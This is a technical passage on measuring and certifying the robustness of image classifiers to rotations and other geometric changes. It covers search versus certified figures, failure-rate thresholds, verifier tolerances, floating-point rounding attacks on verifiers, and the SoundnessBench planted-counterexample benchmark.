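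The averages also limit the gap between the certified figure and the figure from a search. If a search includes the unrotated photograph, $M$ is at least the error on that photograph. For the network with certified training, $U - M$ then averages at most 8.05 − 5.36 = 2.69°, so the gap averages at most 27 points over tolerances from 0° to 10°. At a single tolerance in that range, the gap could still be much larger.

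A network can have a small gap and still steer badly. The ordinarily trained network had an average certified error of 97.56°, which is 90° plus the average distance of the correct angle from straight ahead, so that distance is about 7.56°. On the same photographs, a program that always steered straight ahead would therefore have a certified error of about 7.56°, slightly lower than the 8.05° after certified training. Its output never changes, so $M$ and $U$ would be equal and the gap would be zero at every tolerance. However, its error without rotation would be worse, at about 7.56° compared with 5.36°.

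The same reasoning applies to networks that locate things in a picture. If a network marks a keypoint, such as the corner of a runway, $t$ is a distance in pixels. If it draws a box around an object, the usual measure is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. Higher values of this measure are better, so a stricter tolerance requires more overlap.

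Suppose the correct box is 10 by 10 pixels, and a search finds a rotation that moves the drawn box 2 pixels sideways. The boxes then share 80 pixels and together cover 120, an overlap of 0.67. If the verifier can prove only that the box moves at most 4 pixels sideways, the guaranteed overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The image fails if the required overlap is 0.75, is undecided at 0.5, and is certified at 0.4. Cohen and colleagues plan to extend Super-DeepG to object detection for runways, where its certified figure would depend on the required overlap.

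### Accepted failure rate: how many perturbations may fail

Probabilistic robustness is more lenient than the worst-case definition because an image counts as robust if its failure rate is at most some accepted value $\rho$.

Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong only when it is rotated by between 11° and 11.5°, and the perturbation set is all rotations up to 30° in either direction. The failures make up 0.5/60, or 0.83%, of the range. At $\rho = 1\%$ the image counts as robust, although rotating it by 11.2° produces a wrong answer. A grid with 0.5° spacing would find the failure, and no sound verifier would certify the image as robust in the worst case.

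The choice of $\rho$ can matter more than the choice of search. For the standard MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues, grid search gives an upper bound of 26% on robust accuracy at $\rho = 0$. The average failure rate was about 5.8%, so by the argument about averages used for steering errors, at most 29% of digits can have a failure rate above 20%. Robust accuracy at $\rho = 20\%$ is therefore at least about 71% for the same network and transformations.

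A value of 1% sounds strict, and for a single angle it is, since it allows only 0.6° of a 60° range to fail. With more parameters, a region with a small share of the volume can cover a large part of every parameter's range:

| Parameters | Part of each range that a failing block can cover at $\rho = 1\%$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (rotation) | 1% |
| 3 (rotation and two shifts) | 22% |
| 6 (camera pose) | 46% |
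| 784 (pixel noise on a digit) | 99.4% |

With rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels, an image could fail at every transformation in a block of 12.9° by 1.3 pixels by 1.3 pixels and still pass. A given $\rho$ therefore means different things for different kinds of perturbation.

A larger perturbation set can also make an image look more robust. Suppose an image fails only between 9.5° and 10°. Over rotations of up to 10° in either direction, the failures make up 0.5/20, or 2.5%, and the image fails the test at $\rho = 1\%$. Over rotations of up to 30° in either direction, they make up 0.83%, and it passes. Worst-case robust accuracy can't rise when the set is enlarged, because the larger set contains all the failures of the smaller one.

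### Measuring robustness up to an accepted failure rate

When $\rho$ is above zero, an image can fail at some angles and still count as robust, so a random search can wrongly accept or wrongly reject it. Suppose an experimenter sets $\rho = 1\%$, tests 100 random angles per image and accepts the image if at most one of them fails. An image with a failure rate of 3% passes this test 19% of the time, while an image with a failure rate of 0.5% is wrongly rejected 9% of the time. The resulting figure estimates robust accuracy at $\rho = 1\%$ but isn't an upper bound on it.

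To conclude with 95% confidence that an image's failure rate is at most 1%, the experimenter needs 299 draws with no failures (by the calculation behind the 3/k rule) or 473 draws with at most one failure. The experimenter has to fix the number of draws beforehand, because adding draws until an image passes would lead to accepting too many images.

A verifier that splits the range into intervals can bound the failure rate without statistics, because failures can occur only on intervals it hasn't proved. If it splits a 60° range into 120 equal intervals and proves all but one, the failure rate is at most 1/120, or 0.83%. The image is then certified at $\rho = 1\%$, though not for the worst case. Verifiers usually report only whether every interval was proved, so an image with one unproved interval is counted the same as an image with 120.

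This limit assumes that all angles are equally likely. If they aren't, each interval without a proof is weighted by the probability that a random angle falls in it.

### Stopping tolerance in DeepG and its successors

DeepG searches for the largest error of its fitted line to determine how far to move the line, and the stopping tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets the precision of that search. DeepG stops when the cell with the lowest bound is narrower than $2\varepsilon/L$, where $L$ is the limit on the error's slope. The remaining uncertainty in that cell, $L$ times half its width, is then below $\varepsilon$.

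Because Super-DeepG uses equal cells, Cohen and colleagues can calculate their number $N$ in advance. To match DeepG's precision on an interval of width $w$, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{L\,w}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $L = 0.5$ per degree, an interval of 1° and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives $N = 25$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it gives $N = 250$. For two parameters, the uncertainties add and the cells form a square grid. If both parameters have the same $L$ and $w$ as above, each needs 50 divisions at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or 2,500 cells in total. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the total is 250,000.

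The program subtracts the remaining uncertainty from the lower line and adds it to the upper line. A loose tolerance therefore can't make the proof invalid, but it enlarges the set of images the proof has to cover. For example, if the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the absolute values of the weights add up to 40, moving every pixel limit outward by 0.01 can lower the proven margin by up to 0.4, while moving each by 0.001 can lower it by at most 0.04. If the margin would be at least 0.2 with perfectly placed lines, the verifier may fail to certify the image at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ but will certify it at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

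Durand and colleagues use the search from PWL to check how far a line rises above the pixel's true value. The program records the largest such violation found so far, $J_{\max}$. In an interval of width $w$ with violations $a$ and $b$ at its ends, the violation can reach at most $(a+b)/2 + Lw/2$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the violation. The program splits the interval only if this bound exceeds $J_{\max} + \varepsilon$. When no interval is left to split, it moves the line down by $J_{\max} + \varepsilon$.

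For the example pixel with the line $0.12\,\theta + 0.06$ and a slope limit of 0.05 per degree, the largest violation is 0.02, at 3°. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the search first tests the middle of the whole range, 0° to 6°, and finds this violation. It keeps splitting near 3°, where the possible violation stays above 0.03, and soon stops splitting the outer parts of the range. After seven splits it has eight intervals, the narrowest 0.375° wide, and moves the line down by 0.03. The equal-cell method needs 15 cells for the same result. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that method needs 150 cells and moves the line down by about 0.021, close to the smallest possible correction of 0.02.

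In their tests of camera movements, Durand and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and limited the search to 5,000 steps. If the search reaches its tolerance, the corrected line is valid. If it runs out of steps first, some interval may still contain a violation larger than $J_{\max} + \varepsilon$, and a sound program has to use the highest remaining bound instead. In their separate comparison on plain rotations, the search took no more than 91 steps on average, so it probably rarely reached the step limit.

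### How much the stopping tolerance matters in practice

To compare Super-DeepG with DeepG, Cohen and colleagues chose $N$ from DeepG's tolerance and the largest $L$ of any pixel in the test images:

| Test | Interval size | $\varepsilon$ | Cells $N$ | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST rotation | 1° | 0.001 | 247 | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST rotation | 6° | 0.0001 | 14,500 | 86% | 86% |
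| CIFAR-10 rotation | 1° | 0.0001 | 1,887 | 65% | 65% |
| MNIST scaling | 4 points | 0.006 | 98 | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 scaling | 1 point | 0.001 | 254 | 69% | 75% |
| MNIST shear | 4 points | 0.006 | 64 | 98% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 shear | 2 points | 0.0001 | 2,631 | 69% | 69% |

(For scaling and shear, the intervals are in percentage points.)

The two MNIST rotation tests show that a strict tolerance can't compensate for wide intervals. The test with 6° intervals used a tolerance ten times stricter than the test with 1° intervals, but its certified figure was 12 points lower. Once $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the distance between the best possible lines, reducing it further hardly changes the enclosure, and only smaller intervals or more lines help.

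Two programs set to the same tolerance can still differ in precision. In three of the seven tests, Super-DeepG certified more images than DeepG. One possible reason is that Cohen and colleagues set $N$ for the steepest pixel but computed a separate slope limit for each cell, so the remaining uncertainty for most pixels is well below $\varepsilon$. The two programs also use different methods to bound the network's scores, so the tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

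### The tolerance in a DIRECT search

GeoRobust also has a setting that Wang and colleagues call a tolerance, but it controls which boxes the search splits and doesn't by itself stop the search. A box with margin $m$ at its centre and half-width $h$ qualifies only if, for some slope $K$ that makes it the best candidate,

$$m - K h \;\le\; m_{\min} - \tau\,|m_{\min}|,$$

where $m_{\min}$ is the lowest margin so far. The box must therefore have the potential to improve on this margin by at least a share $\tau$. Wang and colleagues cite values between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ as reasonable.

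In the example with five intervals, the interval from 23.3° to 30° had a margin of 0.3 at its midpoint, the lowest so far. It was the best candidate for slopes up to 0.075 per degree. At that slope, its margin could fall to 0.3 − 0.075 × 3.3 = 0.05, an improvement of 83%, so any reasonable $\tau$ lets the search split it. The possible improvement shrinks as the boxes around a low point get smaller, so a large $\tau$ makes the search leave them earlier.

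If the search skips a box where the margin is slightly positive at the centre but negative nearby, it may miss the failure, and the search figure will be too high. This is unlikely at the usual tolerance settings. With a lowest margin of 0.01 and $\tau = 10^{-3}$, the search skips a box only if searching it could lower that margin by less than 0.00001. This threshold shrinks as the lowest margin approaches zero, where a small reduction could turn a survivor into a failure.

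With unlimited time, even a large $\tau$ would only delay finding a failure, because DIRECT eventually returns to every region. In practice, GeoRobust stops when it reaches its limits on rounds, measurements or depth, so these limits act as one might expect a stopping tolerance to act. If the search otherwise follows the same steps, lowering a limit can only raise the robust accuracy it measures or leave it unchanged, because a shorter search finds no failures that the longer one misses.

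Ending both calculations early therefore widens the gap from both sides.

### Numerical tolerance: when the margin is almost zero

Under the definition of robust accuracy, a tie (a margin of exactly zero) is a failure, but a search program that checks only the predicted class may count it as correct. Many programs break ties by choosing the lowest-numbered class, so a tie between "3" and "8" would count as correct for an image of a 3 and wrong for an image of an 8.

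Exact ties are rare when scores are stored precisely, but they are more common on hardware that stores scores in 16 bits to save time and memory. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart. Scores of 20.001 and 20.006 both become 20, so a small positive or negative margin becomes zero. Comparing the margins in a more precise format avoids this, though the result may then differ from what the deployed system does.

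Near-violations are more common when a verifier reports a counterexample. Some verifiers use an optimization program to search for any point where the margin is zero or less. The program may return a point right at the limit, and it satisfies its conditions only to within a small error. Suppose it reports a margin of −0.0000003, but running the network on the same image gives +0.0000004. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the checker's rule.

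Someone who checks a counterexample for rotation has three comparisons to make:

- Is the angle within the allowed range?
- Does the network, run again on the rotated image, give the scores that the verifier reported?
- Is the margin zero or less?

Each comparison can have its own tolerance. With a lenient tolerance on the angle, a failure at 30.00001° might count as a counterexample for rotations up to 30°. A verifier could also have a valid proof for the same image, if the classifier is right at every angle up to 30° and fails just beyond. The two results would appear to contradict each other, although both are correct for slightly different perturbation sets. At VNN-COMP, where different verifiers are run on the same problems, a judge would need a common rule to tell such a case from a false proof.

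Margins very close to zero hardly affect a search figure for ordinary images. If the lowest margins of 500 images are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected number within 0.0001 of zero is 0.05. Such margins matter more for counterexamples from an optimization program, which may lie right at the limit.

Treating a near-violation as undecided is the cautious way to bracket true robust accuracy. The image still counts as robust in the search figure, because nobody has shown that it fails, but it counts in the certified figure only if a verifier proves it robust. If the checker instead counted every margin below 0.0001 as a failure, the search figure could fall below true robust accuracy.

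## When a search figure is too low or a certified figure too high

Suppose a verifier certifies that a classifier labels a digit correctly at all rotations up to 30 degrees, but a grid search then reports an error on the same digit at 28 degrees. A valid certificate rules out every failure in the perturbation set, so either the search and the verifier tested different claims, or one of them is wrong.

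Such a contradiction can also show up in the totals. If a verifier certifies 68 of 100 images and only 65 of the same images survive the search, at least three images have both a certificate and a failure. In general, the number of contradictory images is at least $|C| - |S|$, where $C$ is the set of certified images and $S$ is the set of survivors. The number can be larger, so the two lists are worth comparing image by image.

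### An order of checks

For each contradictory image, the following checks go roughly from the least work to the most:

1. Rebuild the altered image with the verifier's own rotation code and compare it, pixel by pixel, with the image that the search tested. If they differ, the perturbation sets differ.
2. Check that both results concern the same classifier, including any preprocessing and voting, and the same correct label.
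3. Run the classifier on the altered image again, several times. If the error doesn't recur, it was probably random.
4. Look at the size of the margin. A margin of −0.0000002 suggests a rounding error, while a margin of −2 doesn't.
5. If the failure is still there, the certificate is wrong. With a verifier that computes pixel limits first, check whether every pixel of the altered image lies within its limits. If one doesn't, the error is in the limits. If they all do, it is in the part that bounds the network's margin.

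Some methods are not designed to guarantee that every certificate is correct. Randomized smoothing has a small permitted probability of issuing a false one, and GeoRobust's lower bound is only an estimate.

### Perturbations outside the stated set

A search reports too little robustness if it tests images that the claim doesn't cover, for example because it uses different padding. Durand and colleagues certified 100 CIFAR-10 images against a camera that turns sideways, using five rules for filling in pixels from outside the frame:

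| Padding | Up to 2.5° | Up to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Gray | 33% | 7% |
| Repeat the nearest edge pixel | 42% | 8% |
| Mirror the image (reflection) | 42% | 9% |
| Continue from the opposite edge | 35% | 7% |

At 2.5°, at least eight images have a certificate with reflection padding but not with black padding. If a search with black padding found failures on these images, the certificates for reflection padding could still be correct.

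The table doesn't show how many of the eight would fail, since a missing certificate doesn't prove a failure. Durand and colleagues attribute the difference to the stark borders, which make the images less like those the network saw in training. Part of the difference may come from looser bounds, because a pixel near a black border can change abruptly as the camera turns. On the traffic-sign networks, switching from black to reflection padding changed nothing.

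The order of the processing steps can also change the color of the padding. Many programs subtract the average brightness from an image before classifying it. If a program rotates the image after this subtraction, filling the corners with zeros makes them average gray instead of black.

The choice of interpolation can change an image even more. Nearest-neighbour interpolation can give a pixel a value of 0 where bilinear interpolation gives it 0.49. A certificate for one kind of interpolation does not cover most images produced by the other.

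The two programs may also rotate around different points. The centre of a 28 × 28 digit lies between four pixels, half a pixel from each in both directions. A program that rotates around one of these pixels instead produces the correct rotation plus a small shift, which at 30 degrees is

$$2 \sin(15^\circ) \times \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.37 \text{ pixels}.$$

A certificate for rotation alone doesn't cover a half-pixel shift, which is easy to overlook. When Durand and colleagues reimplemented the PWL verifier, they had to add half-pixel corrections to get exact slopes.

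With several parameters, the shape of the range matters too. "Shifts up to 3 pixels" can mean up to 3 pixels in each direction, which is a square, or a total distance of up to 3 pixels, which is a circle. Certificates from randomized smoothing with equal noise in both directions cover a circle. The 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues covers a square, and 12 of its 25 combinations of shifts lie outside the circle, so an error at one of those 12 doesn't contradict a certificate for the circle.

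### Changes that alter the correct answer

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If the perturbation set includes this rotation, a search counts the answer "9" as a failure. This is correct under the formal definition of robust accuracy, which keeps the original label for every altered image, but it means the classifier can get a lower score for correctly identifying the digit as it now appears.

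A certificate for the same set would instead prove that the classifier still outputs "6" when the digit has become a 9, so a high certified figure would indicate bad classification. Neither search nor certification can detect this problem, because both assume the original label still applies.

Rotations up to 30 degrees shouldn't turn any digit into another, but large shifts can push the object out of the frame, and strong blur can make the object unrecognizable. To find such cases, someone can label the altered images from a sample of the failures without knowing the original labels. If people can't identify the object either, the range of alterations is too wide for the robustness claim.

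### Attacks on the base classifier

With randomized smoothing, a certificate applies to the vote, and a search that tests the base classifier can find errors that the vote never makes. Suppose the base classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every rotated image. The vote is then right at every angle, and its robust accuracy is 100%. A search that tests a single noisy copy at each of 31 angles finds at least one error on

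$$1 - 0.9^{31} = 96\%$$

of the images, so it reports a robust accuracy of 4%.

Voting at each angle solves this only if the vote is large enough. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct class may get just 51% of the votes on average, and one other class the rest. A vote over 100 noisy copies gives the wrong class about 38% of the time, and a vote over 10,000 copies about 2% of the time. The search should therefore use at least as many copies as the deployed classifier.

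### A model that errs at random

Some models give different answers to the same input. For example, a language model may sample its words at random, or a random component meant only for training may still be active during evaluation.

Suppose a model errs on 0.5% of all queries, purely by chance and regardless of how anyone alters the image. A search that tests 775 grid points finds at least one error on

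$$1 - 0.995^{775} = 98\%$$

of the images. The more points the search tests, the worse the model looks:

| Queries per image | Images with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 31 | 14% |
| 775 | 98% |

As the grid gets finer, the measured accuracy of a deterministic classifier falls toward its true robust accuracy. If the classifier makes random errors, the measured accuracy falls toward zero instead, even when no transformation makes errors more likely. The usual rule that the lowest search figure is the most informative therefore doesn't hold for such models.

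The margin of such models at a given angle varies between runs, so the definition of robust accuracy needs a rule for when an angle counts as a failure. One option is to count an angle as a failure only if the model errs there on more than half of all runs. The model above is fully robust by this rule.

To apply the rule, the experimenter tests every failure again. In the example, an image has 3.9 random errors on average across the grid. Rerunning the model once at each of these points and keeping only the errors that recur cuts the share of images with a failure from 98% to 1.9%. A real weakness, where the model errs on 90% of runs, shows up again in 90% of these retests. Running the model 20 times at each suspicious point separates random errors from real weaknesses almost perfectly.

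The retest needs fresh random numbers. Many programs start their random number generator from a fixed seed so that results are reproducible. A retest with the same seed can repeat the same draws and therefore the same random errors.

The original run also can't count toward the estimate, because the experimenter picked the point because of the errors in that run. Suppose the model has a 0.5% error rate at each of the 775 points and answers 100 times at each. The worst point will typically show about four errors, or 4%, but another 100 runs at that point would show 0.5% on average.

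### Different test images

Verifiers are slow, so researchers often run them on 100 images but run the search on a larger or different sample. Chance differences between the samples can then make the certified figure higher than the search figure.

A certified figure of 65% on 100 random test images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} = 4.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

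At 95% confidence, this gives a range of about nine points on either side, from 56% to 74%. More images narrow the range, but slowly:

| Test images | 95% range around 65% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 points |
| 500 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

Suppose a verifier can certify 65% of all possible test images, and 70% survive a search. If each method runs on its own sample of 100 images, the certified figure will be higher than the search figure about one time in five, even though both methods work correctly. This can't happen if both methods use the same 100 images.

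If the search and the verifier tested different images, that can explain why the certified figure is higher than the search figure, but not why the search finds an error on an image that the verifier certified. The simplest solution is to run the search on the images the verifier tested, which usually takes less time than running the verifier again.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

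A certificate can also be wrong for the network as it actually runs, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, numbers have about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. The order in which a program adds up a neuron's inputs can therefore change the output.

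Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such differences can invalidate a proof. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimization problem and passes it to a commercial solver called Gurobi. They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, both to resist pixel noise. For each dataset, they picked 32 images that MIPVerify had certified, and looked for a contradiction in three steps:

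1. Darken the image until it is only just robust according to MIPVerify, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the noise that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Change small patches of pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, keeping every change that lowers the margin of the network as it really runs. Repeat this 1,000 times.

They did this for five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch, a widely used software package. The weights were the same each time. The table shows for how many of the 32 images they found a misclassified image within the range that MIPVerify had declared safe:

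| Computation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 were with the Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. MIPVerify had certified all 32 darkened CIFAR-10 images, a certified figure of 100%, but with the Winograd method the true robust accuracy on them was at most 22%.

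Those images were deliberately chosen, and ordinary images are much less likely to be affected. The largest starting margin that the random changes could overcome was 0.00032. If the lowest margins of 500 images are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected number between 0 and 0.00032 is 0.08. Rounding at the final comparison should therefore hardly change the certified figure for a network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic and was not designed to deceive.

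This estimate leaves out rounding errors inside the verifier, which may be larger. Jia and Rinard cite earlier work in which MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks, apparently without anyone trying to cause errors.

Loose bounds offer some protection against false certificates caused by rounding error. CROWN, an incomplete method, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are usually too low by much more than a rounding error, so an image that is only just robust doesn't get a certificate.

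### Networks designed to deceive a verifier

The protection disappears if an adversary can design the network, for example when a company verifies a network that it received from an untrusted supplier. Jia and Rinard built a network whose last neuron should always output exactly zero. The network compares this output with a constant of 0.0000001, which should always be larger, and CROWN proved that it is. But rounding errors could push the neuron's output above the constant, and Jia and Rinard found inputs for which this happened in all five implementations.

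The designer of this network can hide its suspiciously small margin by multiplying the scores by ten million at the end and limiting them to the range from −2 to 2. The scores then look normal, and a rounding error can produce a margin as large as that of any ordinary mistake. A large negative margin therefore rules out rounding as the cause only if the network comes from a trusted source.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also used rounding errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. They point out that a complete method's guarantee holds only if the network runs in arithmetic of unlimited precision and the verifier is reliable.

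An obvious remedy is a safety buffer, such as verifying noise of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, because nobody has proved that the buffer is larger than the error. They discuss three alternatives:

- An exact solver avoids rounding, but it would probably be too slow, and the network would have to run in exact arithmetic as well.
- A cautious verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Some incomplete verifiers already do this, but the result holds only for the way of computing the network that they assume.
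- A network can restrict its weights and outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are larger than any possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest step removes the error completely.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Szász and colleagues point out that even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly may bound only the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds as it adds, so its output can depend on the order of addition, which can change with the hardware, the software version or the number of images processed at once.

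Lower precision makes the difference much larger. Some chips use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart, eight times as far as in the more common 16-bit format. If the lowest margins of 500 images are again spread evenly between −1 and 1, and all scores lie between 16 and 32, rounding the final scores would turn about 16 positive margins into ties, affecting about 3% of the test set even without an adversary. Rounding inside the network would add further errors.

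Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. A proof that accounts for the rounding of one convolution method may not hold for the Winograd method or bfloat16.

To check whether an existing certificate applies to the deployed network, one can run the verified and deployed networks on the same altered images and record the largest difference between their margins. If the difference never exceeds 0.02 and the verifier proved a margin of at least 0.5, the certificate probably holds for the deployed network too. This evidence comes from a search, however, so the difference could be larger on an untested image. If the verifier reports only "robust" and not the size of the proven margin, there is no proven figure to compare with the difference.

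### Planted counterexamples and verifier bugs

A verifier can be sound in theory and still contain programming errors. The usual test is to compare several verifiers on the same problems, but this doesn't work for problems that only one of them can solve. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

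Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created test cases with known answers. They trained small networks on random inputs (ten numbers or images of 5 × 5 pixels) and planted one counterexample for each of ten inputs per network. A verifier that certifies any of these ten inputs as robust must have a bug.

The counterexamples have to be hard to find, because many verifiers first run a quick attack and start a proof only if it fails. The program therefore trained the network to misclassify the planted points by only a small margin and to correctly classify every nearby point that a gradient attack could find. To keep later training from undoing earlier corrections, the program used the last 300 attack results for each input. On four test networks, training only on the latest result left no hidden counterexamples.

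Zhou and colleagues then attacked each input from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. On those 206 inputs, the search figure is 100% and the true robust accuracy is 0%. The failures are extremely narrow; on two of the networks, changing each pixel by less than a thousandth was enough, on average, to restore the correct answer.

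They tested four verifiers, two of them with two ways of splitting the problem, and one in two versions. Three verifiers gave false proofs:

| Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average pooling | 20 | 7 or 10 | 4 or 10 | 0 |
| With tanh neurons | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All others | 148 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

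(The first row has two numbers where the result depended on how the verifier split the problem.)

The true figure for the vision transformers on these inputs is 0%, but Marabou's certified figure is 95% and the search figure is 100%. Because these two figures are close together and in the expected order, comparing the totals would have made the certificates look correct. Comparing the certificates with the attack results image by image would have done the same.

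The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both verifiers use the software package auto_LiRPA, which had a bug in how it handled average pooling, an operation that replaces each block of pixels with its average. The package treated the blocks as if they never overlapped or had gaps between them, and when they did, it computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Before that, the two verifiers could have agreed on a false proof, so checking one against the other might not have exposed the error.

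The developers suspected a problem in how Marabou works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is still unknown. The 2024 version gave no false proofs, though it doesn't support vision transformers.

Such bugs can greatly inflate a certified figure. On inputs without a planted counterexample, Marabou 2023 reported proofs for 100% of the vision transformer cases and 50% of the tanh cases, while every other verifier that could run these cases proved none of them. The reported proofs are not evidence that these inputs are robust, though some may well be.

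### How much a clean result means

No verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the convolutional networks with ReLU neurons and no pooling, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. This is reassuring for the geometric verifiers, which researchers have mostly tested on similar networks. But a verifier that runs out of time also gives no false proof. PyRAT, the fourth verifier, gave no false proofs, but it also gave no proofs for the ordinary inputs on the networks with average pooling or tanh neurons.

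Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs to see how large an error must be before the benchmark exposes it. In one experiment, they made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use bounds that were too narrow. On four networks, they had to shrink the bounds by 26% to 50% before a verifier gave its first false proof. In another, they made the verifiers skip a random share of the cases into which they split a problem. The first false proof appeared only when the verifiers skipped 38% to 45% of the cases.

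So the benchmark can miss a fairly serious bug. The planted counterexamples lie at the outer edge of the allowed noise, so shrinking the range by a few percent would exclude them. But to give a false proof, the verifier must also prove the rest of the range, and on these networks that was apparently too hard until the bounds were much too narrow. On a network that is easier to verify, a smaller error could produce a false certificate.

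VNN-COMP has since adopted the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that year's version had a counterexample, so any verifier that claimed to prove robustness would probably have a bug. The original benchmark also includes ordinary inputs, so that developers can't assume the right answer is always "not robust". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a version with a second type of network, in which some connections skip layers.

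If a contradiction reveals a bug in the verifier, the bug may have affected every certificate from that version for networks with the same type of layer, including certificates for images on which the search found nothing. Withdrawing the certificate for only the image that revealed the bug is therefore not enough.

### Errors in the pixel limits

SoundnessBench adds noise to the inputs, so it doesn't test for errors in the step where a geometric verifier computes pixel limits for a range of angles. The PWL verifier, for example, finds the steepest slope of each pixel's curve by checking a list of candidate angles. Durand and colleagues found that the original code omitted some candidates, and they added them in their own version. If the steepest slope is at an omitted angle, the program may not shift its lines far enough to enclose every rotated image. Durand and colleagues don't report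 whether this ever led to a false certificate.

They checked their slope limits by sampling each pixel's curve densely and measuring how fast it changed. One can test the finished pixel limits the same way, without running the network. For an MNIST digit, this means rotating the image by 1,000 angles and checking that all 784 pixels stay within their limits, which takes 784,000 simple comparisons. A single violation shows that the limits are wrong, but the test can miss a narrow one between two sampled angles.
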